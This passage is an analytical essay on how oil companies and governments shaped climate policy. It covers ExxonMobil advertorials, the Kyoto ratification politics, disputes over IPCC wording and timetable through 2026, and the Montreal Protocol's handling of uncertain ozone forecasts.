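Swarup's other main objection was that the study blurred the line between Exxon and Mobil. Before the merger, Exxon's scientists made the forecasts while Mobil placed the advertorials, and Mobil could not have contradicted private knowledge that belonged to a competitor. But after the merger, 12 of the 16 ExxonMobil advertorials from 2000 to 2004 that took a position still expressed doubt. Mobil also had knowledge of its own. In a 1983 internal report, it warned that a doubling of carbon dioxide could bring 1.7 to 3.3°C of warming, while noting considerable uncertainty about the effects. In the early 1990s Mobil gave Columbia University's earth science laboratory $25,000 a year for climate modelling, partly so that its scientists could learn from the experts.

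Swarup also cited a critical review by Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in this kind of document analysis. Supran and Oreskes answered that ExxonMobil had paid her to write it for its defence against lawsuits, that Swarup did not disclose the payment, and that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. The payment is a reason to check the review but does not refute it. Supran and Oreskes have interests too. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which supports climate campaigns, helped pay for their 2017 study, and both have given expert help in some of the lawsuits and supported campaigns to sell fossil fuel shares. It would be more useful for outsiders to code the same documents without knowing which company or hypothesis was involved. According to Supran and Oreskes, however, Swarup did not challenge their findings about any of the 187 documents.

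### How the doubt reached the Kyoto talks

The advertisements were aimed at governments as well as newspaper readers. In a 1997 advertorial, shortly before countries met in Kyoto to agree on limits for industrialised countries' emissions, Mobil called the science inconclusive and urged, "Let's not rush to a decision at Kyoto." In another that year, it made the more constructive proposal of resolving the doubt through an international research effort that would reach a consensus within a set time. But governments had already set up the IPCC for much the same purpose, and in 2001 ExxonMobil gave reporters talking points that questioned the panel's scientific authority.

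Companies also worked through the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group that American businesses and trade associations founded in 1989. Its members included oil, coal, electricity and car companies, and its representatives attended the UN talks as observers. The coalition questioned the evidence for human-caused warming and warned that emission limits would damage the economy. In 1997 it backed an advertising campaign that cost about $13 million and attacked the planned treaty, mainly for exempting developing countries and raising energy prices.

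The coalition's technical advisers were less sceptical in private. In 1995 a committee led by Leonard Bernstein, a Mobil scientist, drafted a primer on climate science for the members. The draft accepted the basic physics of the greenhouse effect and that human emissions could change the climate, but treated the size and timing of the change as uncertain. One section found rival explanations, such as changes in the sun, unconvincing as arguments against the mainstream view. The coalition removed that section before distributing the primer, and the draft became public more than a decade later through a lawsuit. The deletion is stronger evidence of bad faith than the doubts left in the primer, because the deleted section answered arguments that opponents of the treaty were using in public.

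In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's main trade association, convened a group to plan a campaign against the Kyoto Protocol. The group included Exxon, Chevron, a large electricity company and several conservative policy groups. In a draft plan, they proposed recruiting and training scientists who had not yet spoken publicly on climate, and supplying material to journalists, teachers and members of Congress. They would measure success by how far the public and the media came to regard uncertainty about the science as normal. This goal did not depend on what new research might show. The draft leaked within weeks, so it is good evidence of what the group intended, but it provides little evidence of how much of the plan the companies carried out.

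### The lawsuits in 2026

Dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued oil companies, many citing these documents. The most advanced test of whether such cases can go ahead is a 2018 suit by the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, which seeks compensation for local climate damage from Exxon and Suncor, a Canadian oil company. The case has not reached trial. On 5 October 2026 the US Supreme Court heard the companies' argument that the Constitution and the federal Clean Air Act bar such claims under state law. The Trump administration supported the companies.

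Drugmand (2026) reported in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that Boulder's lawyer argued the case was about deception rather than emissions. Justice Elena Kagan noted a similarity to lawsuits against tobacco and opioid companies, but also suggested that Boulder's theory of injury depended on excessive emissions. Several justices doubted the companies' broad constitutional argument, and some asked whether the court should hear the case before the Colorado courts had finished with it. If the court dismisses it for that reason, Boulder can proceed. Kusnetz (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that a victory for the companies could end more than two dozen similar claims. The decision was still pending in early December 2026.

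The Supreme Court is not deciding whether the companies misled anyone. In 2022 the Philippines' Commission on Human Rights found that large fossil fuel producers, including ExxonMobil, had wilfully obscured climate science to prevent action. The commission is not a court and awarded no damages. ExxonMobil won a trial in New York in 2019, but that case concerned what it had told investors about its accounting for future climate costs, so the ruling did not clear it of misleading the public about the science.

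### How much delay the companies caused

Even proof that oil companies deceived the public would not show how much the deception affected policy. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto agreement, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, and Chuck Hagel of Nebraska. The resolution opposed any agreement that bound the United States without also binding developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. John Kerry, later a leading advocate of climate action, voted for it. The Kyoto agreement exempted developing countries, and President Clinton never asked the Senate to ratify it.

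Ratification requires two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents can stop a treaty in a full Senate. Scientific doubt can be blamed for the American refusal only if, without it, at least 67 senators would have accepted an agreement that left out China and India. The vote makes that unlikely. A senator could believe all of Exxon's projections and still object that American factories would pay while their competitors did not.

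However, the companies had some influence on the senators' economic reasons. Mobil had warned in a 1996 advertorial that if developed countries acted alone, their industries would move abroad, and the Global Climate Coalition made the same argument. Lobbying on costs may have had more effect than disputing the science, but it is a normal part of politics, and companies can do it honestly. Doubt about the science probably helped the lobbying by making the costs seem less worth paying.

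Doubt had a clearer role in 2001. When President George W. Bush announced his opposition to the Kyoto agreement, he cited the exemption for developing countries and the harm to the economy, and he also mentioned incomplete scientific knowledge of the causes of climate change. A State Department official met the coalition that June, and the official's briefing notes attributed Bush's decision partly to the coalition's input. The notes are weak evidence of how much that input mattered, because officials have reasons to flatter lobbyists.

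The American withdrawal delayed the treaty, which could take effect only after countries responsible for 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States had produced about 36% of those emissions and Russia about 17%, so once the United States withdrew, the treaty could not reach 55% without Russia. Russia did not ratify until late 2004, and the treaty took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after the Kyoto conference. It is fair to blame the companies for part of that delay, but the surviving evidence is not enough to estimate how many years they added.

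## Governments' disputes over climate panel reports and their timetable

Governments help to word the findings of the IPCC, the panel that assesses climate science, whereas oil companies could only criticise them from outside. The panel's 195 member countries approve the summary of every report line by line and decide when the reports come out. Governments that dislike a forecast have tried to weaken its wording, and some have declined to endorse it. Since 2024, governments have argued mainly about the publication dates.

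### How governments approve a summary

Volunteer scientists write the reports in three working groups, on the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways of cutting emissions. Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments on the last. Government delegates then meet the authors, usually for about a week, to go through the summary for policymakers. Each sentence goes up on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the chair moves on once nobody objects. Governments accept the much longer chapters behind the summary without debating each line.

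The authors can refuse wording that the chapters do not support, so a delegation has little chance of inserting a false claim but can more easily soften or omit a finding. In March 2023, when governments met in Switzerland to approve the last summary of the Sixth Assessment Report, China tried to cut the finding that carbon emissions must fall by two-thirds in 12 years to keep warming to 1.5°C. Quartz reported that China was willing to leave the same figures in a chart, where journalists and negotiators are less likely to quote them.

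Line-by-line approval lets a sceptical government veto wording and help write the estimate of harm that other governments will use. In return, the panel gets some commitment, because a government will find it awkward to dispute a sentence in treaty talks after approving it.

### Disputes over wording

In November 1995 the working group on physical science met in Madrid to agree on wording about whether people were already changing the climate. The authors had written in the draft that the balance of evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait led the objections, and delegates tried several alternatives before Bert Bolin, the panel's chair, proposed "discernible".

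An influence can be discernible, or large enough to detect, without being appreciable, or large enough to matter. The main new evidence was that the pattern of recent warming resembled the one that models predicted from human emissions. This helped more to show that an influence existed than to show its size, so the objectors arguably made the sentence more accurate. Ministers still used the report to justify binding emission targets at a climate conference in Geneva in July 1996. A group of mostly oil-exporting countries objected, as did Russia, and the conference could only take note of the ministers' declaration, not adopt it. Governments nevertheless agreed on the Kyoto targets the following year.

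In 2015, governments asked the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. They approved the report's summary in South Korea in October 2018, including the finding that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. At the UN climate conference in Poland that December, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. Without consensus, the item moved to the next session under the rules. The conference ended by welcoming the report's "timely completion", and governments closed the matter in June 2019 by thanking the IPCC.

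All four governments had allowed the summary to be approved two months before. The United States had at least stated then that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Doubt about the science does not easily explain the others' refusal, because they had already had a week to raise it with the authors. Declining to welcome the report kept its numbers from becoming an agreed starting point for negotiations and did the four governments little harm.

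During work on the Sixth Assessment Report, Saudi Arabia pressed for the word "unabated" before "fossil fuels", meaning fuels burned without capturing most of the emissions. Adding the word narrows a call to cut fossil fuel use, which would otherwise threaten all oil sales, and leaves room for oil and gas with carbon capture. The qualifier has a scientific basis, since many of the modelled routes to low emissions include some carbon capture. A footnote in the 2022 summary on cutting emissions gave a demanding example, a power plant that captures at least 90% of its carbon dioxide. But negotiators can use the word without the footnote and argue later about how much capture is enough. Quartz reported that Norway, another oil and gas exporter, also weakened language on cutting emissions.

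### Diagnosing a delegation that wants no agreement

Any one of these interventions could come from a government that is bargaining hard. Depledge's 2008 article was about how to tell such a government from an obstructionist. A hard bargainer makes concessions to get a deal it wants, whereas an obstructionist prefers no deal to any on offer, so concessions to it do not bring it closer to accepting one. An obstructionist's aim shows only in a long record of conduct, and Depledge looked for it in Saudi Arabia's economic interests, positions and tactics.

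Saudi Arabia depended on oil exports and expected to lose from any effective climate treaty. Its delegates tied help for poor countries facing climate damage to compensation for oil exporters, so that neither could advance without the other. They also raised procedural objections across many unrelated parts of the talks. Saudi Arabia joined the Kyoto Protocol in January 2005, about two weeks before it took effect. By then it could no longer stop the protocol by staying out, and joining gave it a say in how the protocol would work.

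This evidence is circumstantial and concerns what the Saudi government wanted more than what it believed. Depledge ended her article by suggesting that the Saudi stance might be about to change, but fifteen years later she and her colleagues found the same aim behind newer arguments.

### Six meetings without a timetable

The seventh assessment began in July 2023. In Istanbul in January 2024, governments agreed to complete its final synthesis by late 2029 but could not agree on when to publish the three working group reports that come first. They failed again to set those dates in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and, in October 2026, Addis Ababa. Governments took between seven months and just under two years to settle the dates in the six earlier cycles, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff, but more than three years have passed in this one.

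Governments disagree over whether to time the panel's reports for the global stocktake, a review that countries hold every five years under the Paris Agreement to judge their collective progress and guide their next targets. The second stocktake will end at a UN conference in November 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want all three reports by then. Basu (2026) reported in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya resist fitting the schedule to that deadline.

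In Lima in October 2025, the scientists who chair the working groups offered a compromise with longer reviews and two-month gaps between approval meetings. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–30 October 2025* (2025), by reporters who sit in on the closed sessions, lists Vanuatu, Palau, Nauru, Jamaica and Haiti among the compromise's supporters. India and Saudi Arabia asked for completion in 2029, and Kenya said reviewers would still face years of back-to-back work. Russia suggested that governments either use whatever was ready for the stocktake or postpone it.

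Delegates had reduced seven proposals to four by the end of the Addis Ababa meeting. Bomzan (2026) listed the dates in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions | Months from start of cycle to last report | Reports ready before the stocktake ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 62 | all three |
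| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 67 | two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 72 | one |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 63 | all three |

The first option is the Lima compromise. The third was developed from Saudi and Indian submissions, and Russia called it ideal. Even under the fast options, two of the reports would arrive too late for the stocktake's technical phase, which ends in June 2028, and would inform only the final political phase.

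Bomzan, writing for Third World Network, a group of non-governmental observers, presented the slower schedule as a reasonable pace that would avoid politicising the science. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the same meeting gave more space to the dismay, quoting a Pacific island envoy who blamed "a handful of countries" for delaying science that could save lives. The two accounts agree on the main facts, including that the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session without dates or a budget for 2027.

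The budget had become part of the dispute because the rival schedules diverge during 2027, and the panel has to know which author meetings and reviews to pay for that year. Without a budget by the end of December, the secretariat could not have spent the money it had. Governments met online in early December and agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that session. They put off deciding the timetable until their meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC announced that its work could continue, but Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science working group, called the announcement "misleading" because the conditions would be very difficult, as quoted in Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

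Under the IPCC's rules, members should seek consensus but may vote on procedural matters. A publication schedule looks procedural, so a vote might have settled the dates. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia and India asked for a rule requiring consensus on every decision, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). The Netherlands opposed broadening the requirement. The majority still has good reason to hesitate before forcing a vote, because the losing governments would go on to review the summaries line by line.

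### The case for a slower schedule

Kenya's complaint is partly about who gets to contribute research. The IPCC assesses published studies, and scientists in poor countries face more obstacles to publishing. Patricia Nying'uro, who coordinates Kenya's work with the panel, has argued that the faster schedule leaves developing countries too little time to do studies, publish them and contribute. A later cut-off date would let in papers that a faster schedule would miss, including some on places about which little is known.

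Governments also need time to review the drafts. In each country, an official has to find experts, collect their comments and submit them by a deadline. A rich country can assign a team to each report, but in a small ministry the same few people may have to review one draft after another, or two at once, while also attending the climate talks. Kenya was particularly worried about the report on impacts, which has the most chapters and covers the damage that poor countries fear most.

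Supporters of the 2028 dates deny that the schedule is rushed, but past assessments only partly support them. The Lima compromise would take 62 months from the start of the cycle to the last working group report. The fourth assessment took 61 months, but its authors had much less research to read. The fifth took 72 months, and the sixth, slowed by the pandemic and three special reports, took 78. The slow option would take 72 months, the same as the fifth.

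India also objects in principle. It told the Lima meeting that the stocktake is extraneous to the IPCC and that no rule obliges the panel to meet the stocktake's deadline. During the sixth assessment, a task group on matching the panel's cycles of about seven years with a five-yearly stocktake ended in deadlock. India also argued in Bangkok that hurrying now would not solve the mismatch, because reports from the next cycle could not be ready for the third stocktake. On the other side, Skea cited a rule that the panel should coordinate its sessions with related international meetings as far as possible, and the first stocktake ended with an invitation to the IPCC to provide timely information for the second.

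The best reply to Kenya and India comes from countries with even fewer resources. Many small island states and some of the least developed countries accepted the compromise. São Tomé and Príncipe said that a longer cycle would put more strain on its government. Authors work unpaid, so a longer schedule can drive out scientists whose employers will not keep releasing them for the work, and it gives those who remain more papers to assess. Australia argued that countries with little climate science of their own rely on the IPCC's reports to take part in international meetings at all.

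### Signs of bad faith in the timetable dispute

Kenya's conduct fits its stated reasons. It asked the panel to pay for a second delegate from each developing country at every session, which would address the problem it describes. More than 30 other African governments warned before the December session that poor electricity and internet connections would make it hard to take part online, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to do so. In Hangzhou, the talks overran by more than 30 hours and many small delegations missed the final decisions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*.

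The evidence on whether India is stalling is mixed. Its objections have stayed much the same from one meeting to the next, and it has supported specific later dates, both of which count against stalling. In Bangkok, India and Saudi Arabia pushed to put the timetable on the agenda, while several European governments preferred informal talks. Some small delegations had stayed away because the timetable was not on the provisional agenda, so the timing also suited the governments that wanted a slower schedule. In Lima, however, India suggested that the panel keep the existing cut-off date for research and extend the rest of the schedule, which would help reviewers but not the researchers who need longer to publish.

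Saudi Arabia makes the same arguments as Kenya but has a very different history. In Lima it asked the panel to delete paragraphs noting the forecast budgets for 2027 and 2028, saying they might prejudge the schedule. It has the money to review drafts quickly, though it could still object on behalf of countries that do not. Russia applied an uneven standard in Addis Ababa. It treated the harm from haste as serious but dismissed as "minimal" the risk that delay would cause the panel to lose authors and leave its literature out of date.

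There is little evidence about what the parties privately believe. Three delegates told Climate Home, in a report republished by PINA, a Pacific news service, that Chinese officials took a different position in closed meetings than in public. They thought China and some richer developing countries wanted to keep the reports out of the stocktake for fear of pressure to cut emissions. The delegates were anonymous and describing their opponents' motives. Farber (2026), in *Climate Science Under Attack, in the Name of Global Equity*, also blames a coalition of fossil fuel interests. Another of the six signs, investment in something a party calls remote, does not apply to a dispute over dates.

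Two of the signs could still produce clearer evidence: how a party responds to cheap remedies, and how it responds to ways of learning more. Richer governments could offer to pay for reviewers and a second delegate in return for agreement to the 2028 dates. A country short of staff would have reason to accept, while one that wanted the reports to miss the stocktake would have to find another objection. In Lima, Germany, Belgium and Canada supported paying for second delegates only at the meetings that approve reports, and the panel deferred the question. The panel's trust fund was already short of money, but the rich countries' reluctance makes it harder to dismiss the complaint about capacity as a pretext. Kari De Pryck, who studies obstruction in the climate talks, told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction and that some of the comments on inclusivity were also legitimate, which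 is the fairest judgement of the coalition on the available evidence.

### What a late report achieves

When a delegation disputes a sentence, the report's authors can point to the chapter that supports it. They have no such authority over the timetable, because no study can show how many weeks Kenya's experts need. A government can also ask for more time without taking a position on the climate, which spares it the embarrassment of denying well-established science. Delay affects every finding in a report, while a night of argument over wording might weaken one sentence.

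The stocktake's fixed date makes a short delay much more harmful. The fast and slow options for the report on cutting emissions are only ten months apart, September 2028 and July 2029, but if the report misses the 2028 stocktake, the next one is not until 2033. Governments will make their decision whether or not the report is ready, so delaying it leaves them knowing less when they decide, and the usual argument for waiting to learn more does not apply.

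Countries would have other evidence in 2028, including the first of the three new reports, the sixth assessment and the UN Environment Programme's annual comparison of pledges with the cuts needed. But the sixth assessment will be at least five years old, and governments do not approve the annual comparison line by line, so a delegation can dismiss it without contradicting itself. Bill Hare, head of the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors had taken part in the first stocktake's workshops and challenged countries' arguments. Without new reports on impacts and on cutting emissions, they would have less evidence for challenging such arguments in 2028.

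Timely reports might change less than their supporters hope. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the UN climate secretariat, expected them to increase the pressure for ambitious decisions but not to alter governments' basic interests. A late report could still influence individual countries. Benoît Faraco, France's climate envoy, said the next assessment would shape commitments expected in 2028 and 2030 (The Brussels Times, *UN fails to agree on climate science report*, 2026). Even the slowest option would deliver it before the 2030 commitments.

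The scientists have kept drafting while governments argue, so the faster schedule may still be possible. But Skea warned in April 2026 that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. The panel will not discuss the dates again until March 2027, so governments that want the reports published after the stocktake could get that outcome without the panel agreeing to it.

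## The ozone treaty, agreed while the forecasts were disputed

In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 50%. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. Scientists suspected that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, but they had not established that ozone was declining worldwide. The leading American forecast of the eventual ozone loss had more than doubled between 1976 and 1979, then fallen by about four-fifths by 1984. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had argued for years that governments should wait for better science. Governments signed the treaty anyway, and by 1992 they had replaced the 50% cut with a ban.

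### Forecasts that rose and fell

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and break apart there, releasing chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a second reaction and can then react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Chemists could demonstrate these reactions in a laboratory, but forecasting the total ozone loss was harder because it depended on the speed of many competing reactions.

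The US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of the eventual ozone loss. The figures below come from accounts written at the time: Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*, Jacobs's *New assessments of ozone depletion* (1980), and The Christian Science Monitor's *Ozone less endangered*.

| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7%, with a range of 2–20% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
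| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The theory changed little. In *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to the 1982 report, Cicerone explained that the estimates moved mainly because laboratories revised the speeds of particular reactions and modellers added reactions they had left out. He had no serious doubt that chlorine would strongly attack ozone about 40 kilometres up. The uncertainty was mostly below 30 kilometres, where extra ozone might form and offset the loss. He also warned that the estimates might keep rising and falling.

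All three later estimates fall within the 1976 range of 2–20%, so the swings were less damaging to the science than they looked. A more confident forecast, by researchers on a NASA project, did worse. They put the most probable loss at 15–18%, with a 95% chance that it lay between 7.5% and 29.8%, according to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980). Four years later the Academy's estimate was below that entire range.

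### The arguments for waiting

The Academy's 1976 report contained a good argument for a short delay. The Academy calculated that halving CFC releases in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than a sixth of 1%, and it expected measurements in those two years to reduce the uncertainty considerably. American agencies nevertheless began planning restrictions on aerosols within a month, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. The expected reduction in uncertainty did not come, since the next estimate of ozone loss was more than twice as high and the two after that were much lower.

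In the mid-1970s, DuPont asked for a delay of two to three years. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy, describes how DuPont joined other producers in paying $3–5 million for academic research and pledged to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat". This was a conditional commitment, but the condition was vague and DuPont would decide for itself whether the research had met it.

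After the 1979 estimate, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending controls beyond aerosols and eventually banning CFCs. DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association of producers and users, to resist the proposal. When the estimates fell, DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. It thus cut back its preparations in response to lower estimates, though the higher one had not persuaded it to support regulation. DuPont had some excuse because, according to Jacobs, a British government report described estimates like the Academy's as being of doubtful significance, and customers were unlikely to pay more for substitutes while CFCs remained legal.

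Industry also relied on the lack of any measured ozone loss. In 1981 it gave UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, a paper that cited three statistical studies, one by DuPont. The studies estimated that ozone had increased by 0.8%, 1.7% and 1.0% during the 1970s, with margins of error of 1.2 to 2 percentage points, so none of the increases was clearly different from zero. These measurements were weak evidence against the theory, because the Academy's 1976 forecast implied that CFCs had so far destroyed only about 0.5% of the ozone, and natural fluctuations of up to 5% could hide a loss that small.

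The Alliance did not have to work very hard in the early 1980s, because public interest had faded once aerosols no longer contained CFCs and the Reagan administration disliked regulation. In 1984 The Christian Science Monitor commented that the United States seemed to have "acted more out of fear than foresight". Sceptics continued to use the swings in the forecasts for years, and Reason's *The Hole Story* recounted them in 1992.

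### What negotiators knew in September 1987

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Forecasters had expected only a gradual decline over many decades. When governments signed the treaty, some scientists blamed industrial chlorine and others still suspected natural causes. The public found the "hole" much more frightening than a downward trend on a graph, and Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that it drove the negotiations politically before it could serve as scientific evidence for a treaty.

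Negotiators had better evidence for some less dramatic facts. CFCs stayed in the atmosphere for a long time, and laboratory work had shown that chlorine destroys ozone. World production was also growing again, because refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had made up for the decline in aerosols. The Academy's earlier estimates had assumed constant emissions, but in June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran models with rising production and found significant ozone losses in almost every scenario.

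That September, DuPont announced that it supported an international limit on CFC emissions. It still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard and that the long-term uncertainties were large. In the 1970s it had expected these uncertainties to be resolved fairly soon and reasoned that governments could wait. It now thought resolving them could take decades, so it concluded that a limit would be prudent in the meantime.

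### How the treaty allowed for doubt

The first controls were modest. Under Article 2, industrialised countries had to freeze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of those levels from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. They also had to freeze consumption of three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Article 5 gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person ten more years to comply.

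The 50% cut would happen automatically unless the parties voted to stop it. Article 2(4) required a two-thirds majority of those voting, representing at least two-thirds of the parties' consumption. A draft that UNEP circulated before the conference had set the consumption threshold at half of the world total, so the final text made the cut harder to cancel. Doubtful governments would have had to persuade most of the others to abandon the cut, whereas under a consensus rule a single objection could have blocked it.

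Article 6 required the parties to assess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each assessment, they had to appoint panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and the panels had a year to report. Governments therefore knew when new evidence would arrive and which decisions it would inform.

Article 2(9) then allowed the parties to adjust the controls in response. They had to seek consensus first, but if that failed, two-thirds of those voting could decide, provided they represented at least half of the parties' consumption. The decision bound every party six months after the official notice, including those that had voted against it, and no parliament had to ratify it. Countries gave up a large amount of national control, but the consumption requirement protected the biggest users from being outvoted by many small ones,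 and the procedure applied only to substances already on the treaty's list. The parties could add others under Article 2(10) by a two-thirds vote, but these amendments bound only the countries that ratified them.

DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, reported that 170 countries belonged to the treaty in September 1999. Of these, 136 had ratified the amendments agreed in London in 1990 and 99 had ratified those agreed in Copenhagen in 1992, while adjustments agreed at the same meetings bound all 170.

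Governments also had trade reasons to join. Article 4 required parties to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year, and later to restrict imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators. It also became harder for non-parties to buy the chemicals from parties. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 Article 3 did not let a country subtract exports to non-parties. A country that made 100 tonnes and exported 30 would have a consumption of 70 tonnes if the buyer was a party and 100 if it was not. Non-parties could avoid the import bans by showing that they were complying with the controls.

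The entry-into-force rule in Article 16 strengthened these limits. It required at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. Once the treaty took effect, a producer outside it would soon lose access to at least two-thirds of the market, measured by 1986 consumption. The rule also meant that the first countries to ratify would not be acting alone. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) lists ratifications by the European Community, West Germany and the United Kingdom on 16 December 1988, about two weeks before the treaty took effect.

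The chance to revise the treaty may have helped hesitant governments sign. The conference record, UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), includes a Soviet declaration asking the parties to correct several articles at their first meeting. The Soviet delegation nevertheless considered the text ready for signing.

### From a 50% cut to a ban on CFC-12

CFC-12, a common refrigerant, shows how the procedure worked. The 1987 text would have let industrialised countries keep using CFCs at half their 1986 level indefinitely. Soon after the signing, scientists flying instruments over Antarctica found chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine reacts with ozone. This was strong evidence linking chlorine to the ozone hole. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already declined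 by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter.

The parties met in London in June 1990 and agreed to end production of CFC-12 and the other listed CFCs by 2000. Their *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) cited the Article 6 assessments as the basis for the decision. The adjustments took effect in March 1991, about eight months after the meeting, whereas the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to come into force. In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties brought the CFC deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace, attributed this later deadline partly to the chemical industry's interest in prolonging sales there.

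The ban on CFC-12 led carmakers to replace it in air conditioners with HFC-134a, which does not destroy ozone but is a powerful greenhouse gas. In 2016, governments agreed to reduce HFCs, the family of chemicals that includes HFC-134a, through an amendment that countries had to ratify.

### Why DuPont gave up CFCs

In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, and early in March its chairman refused. The Ozone Trends Panel then published its findings. About three weeks after the refusal, DuPont announced that it would phase out production as substitutes became available, according to the timeline in *Additional Dates of Interest*.

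DuPont said it had followed the evidence. McFarland was the only industry member of the panel. As soon as the report was public, he and Steed recommended ending production, and senior managers agreed within a week. A company official later testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects during that week.

Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to money and the threat of regulation. The American aerosol ban had left producers with too much capacity, and the main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill and capital to make them. But customers would not buy them while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. It also feared that the EPA would impose stricter rules at home, which would leave its European rivals free to keep selling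 CFCs. In 1986 those rivals suspected that DuPont supported a limit because it had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes.

Neither the prospect of selling substitutes nor the scientific evidence fully explains DuPont's decision. If the company had wanted only to sell substitutes, it would have had little reason to prefer a transition of 20 to 30 years in 1987 or to refuse the senators in March 1988. But the evidence does not explain why it had accepted a limit in 1986, when it still saw no immediate hazard. Most likely, the prospect of selling substitutes made a phase-out tolerable, and the panel's findings determined when DuPont announced it. The findings also made stricter regulation more likely, so by then both motives favored a phase-out.

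DuPont's conduct shows fewer signs of bad faith than Exxon's. It paid for research that could have proved it wrong, and it changed its public position within months of its scientists' 1986 findings. It said in advance what would change its mind, although not precisely enough for anyone to hold it to the promise. Its spending on substitutes also fell when it was saying that the danger had receded, which is consistent with it believing this. The evidence against DuPont is that it responded unevenly to rising and falling forecasts and tended to find new objections. After accepting a phase-out of CFCs, it argued about the speed, and then against limits on some of the replacements.

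DuPont also treated its own cost forecasts as far more certain than the forecasts of harm. In the 1970s a spokesman defended CFCs by citing $8 billion a year in related economic activity, far more than the cost of switching to something else. In January 1990 the company testified that a phase-out by mid-1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects industry warnings. By 1991 DuPont executives were encouraging the EPA to move faster. DeSombre found that the switch cost far less than many had predicted.

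### How far the case carries over

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the ozone treaty worked because it changed countries' incentives. Trade restrictions penalized countries that stayed out once others had joined, and payments from a fund agreed in 1990 helped poorer countries comply. On this view, better forecasts alone would not have produced nearly universal membership. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that politics, science and economic incentives were all necessary. Their account fits the sequence of events better, because governments tightened the controls after scientists had linked chlorine to the ozone hole and measured ozone losses elsewhere.

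However, the incentives were unusually favourable. The substitutes were expensive per kilogram but added little to the price of a refrigerator, because CFCs were only a small part of its cost. If CFCs accounted for 1% of the cost, a replacement at five times the price would add 4%. Some users found even cheaper alternatives. Electronics companies, for example, began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped needing to clean them. Fossil fuels are a much larger part of the economy than CFCs were, and oil companies have less to gain from replacing their product than CFC makers did. The US Senate unanimously approved the ozone treaty in March 1988, and nine years later it unanimously opposed a Kyoto-style climate agreement.

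Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated the CFC market, so negotiators could deal with most of the industry at once. The firms that expected to lose from a ban were often the ones best placed to sell the replacements.

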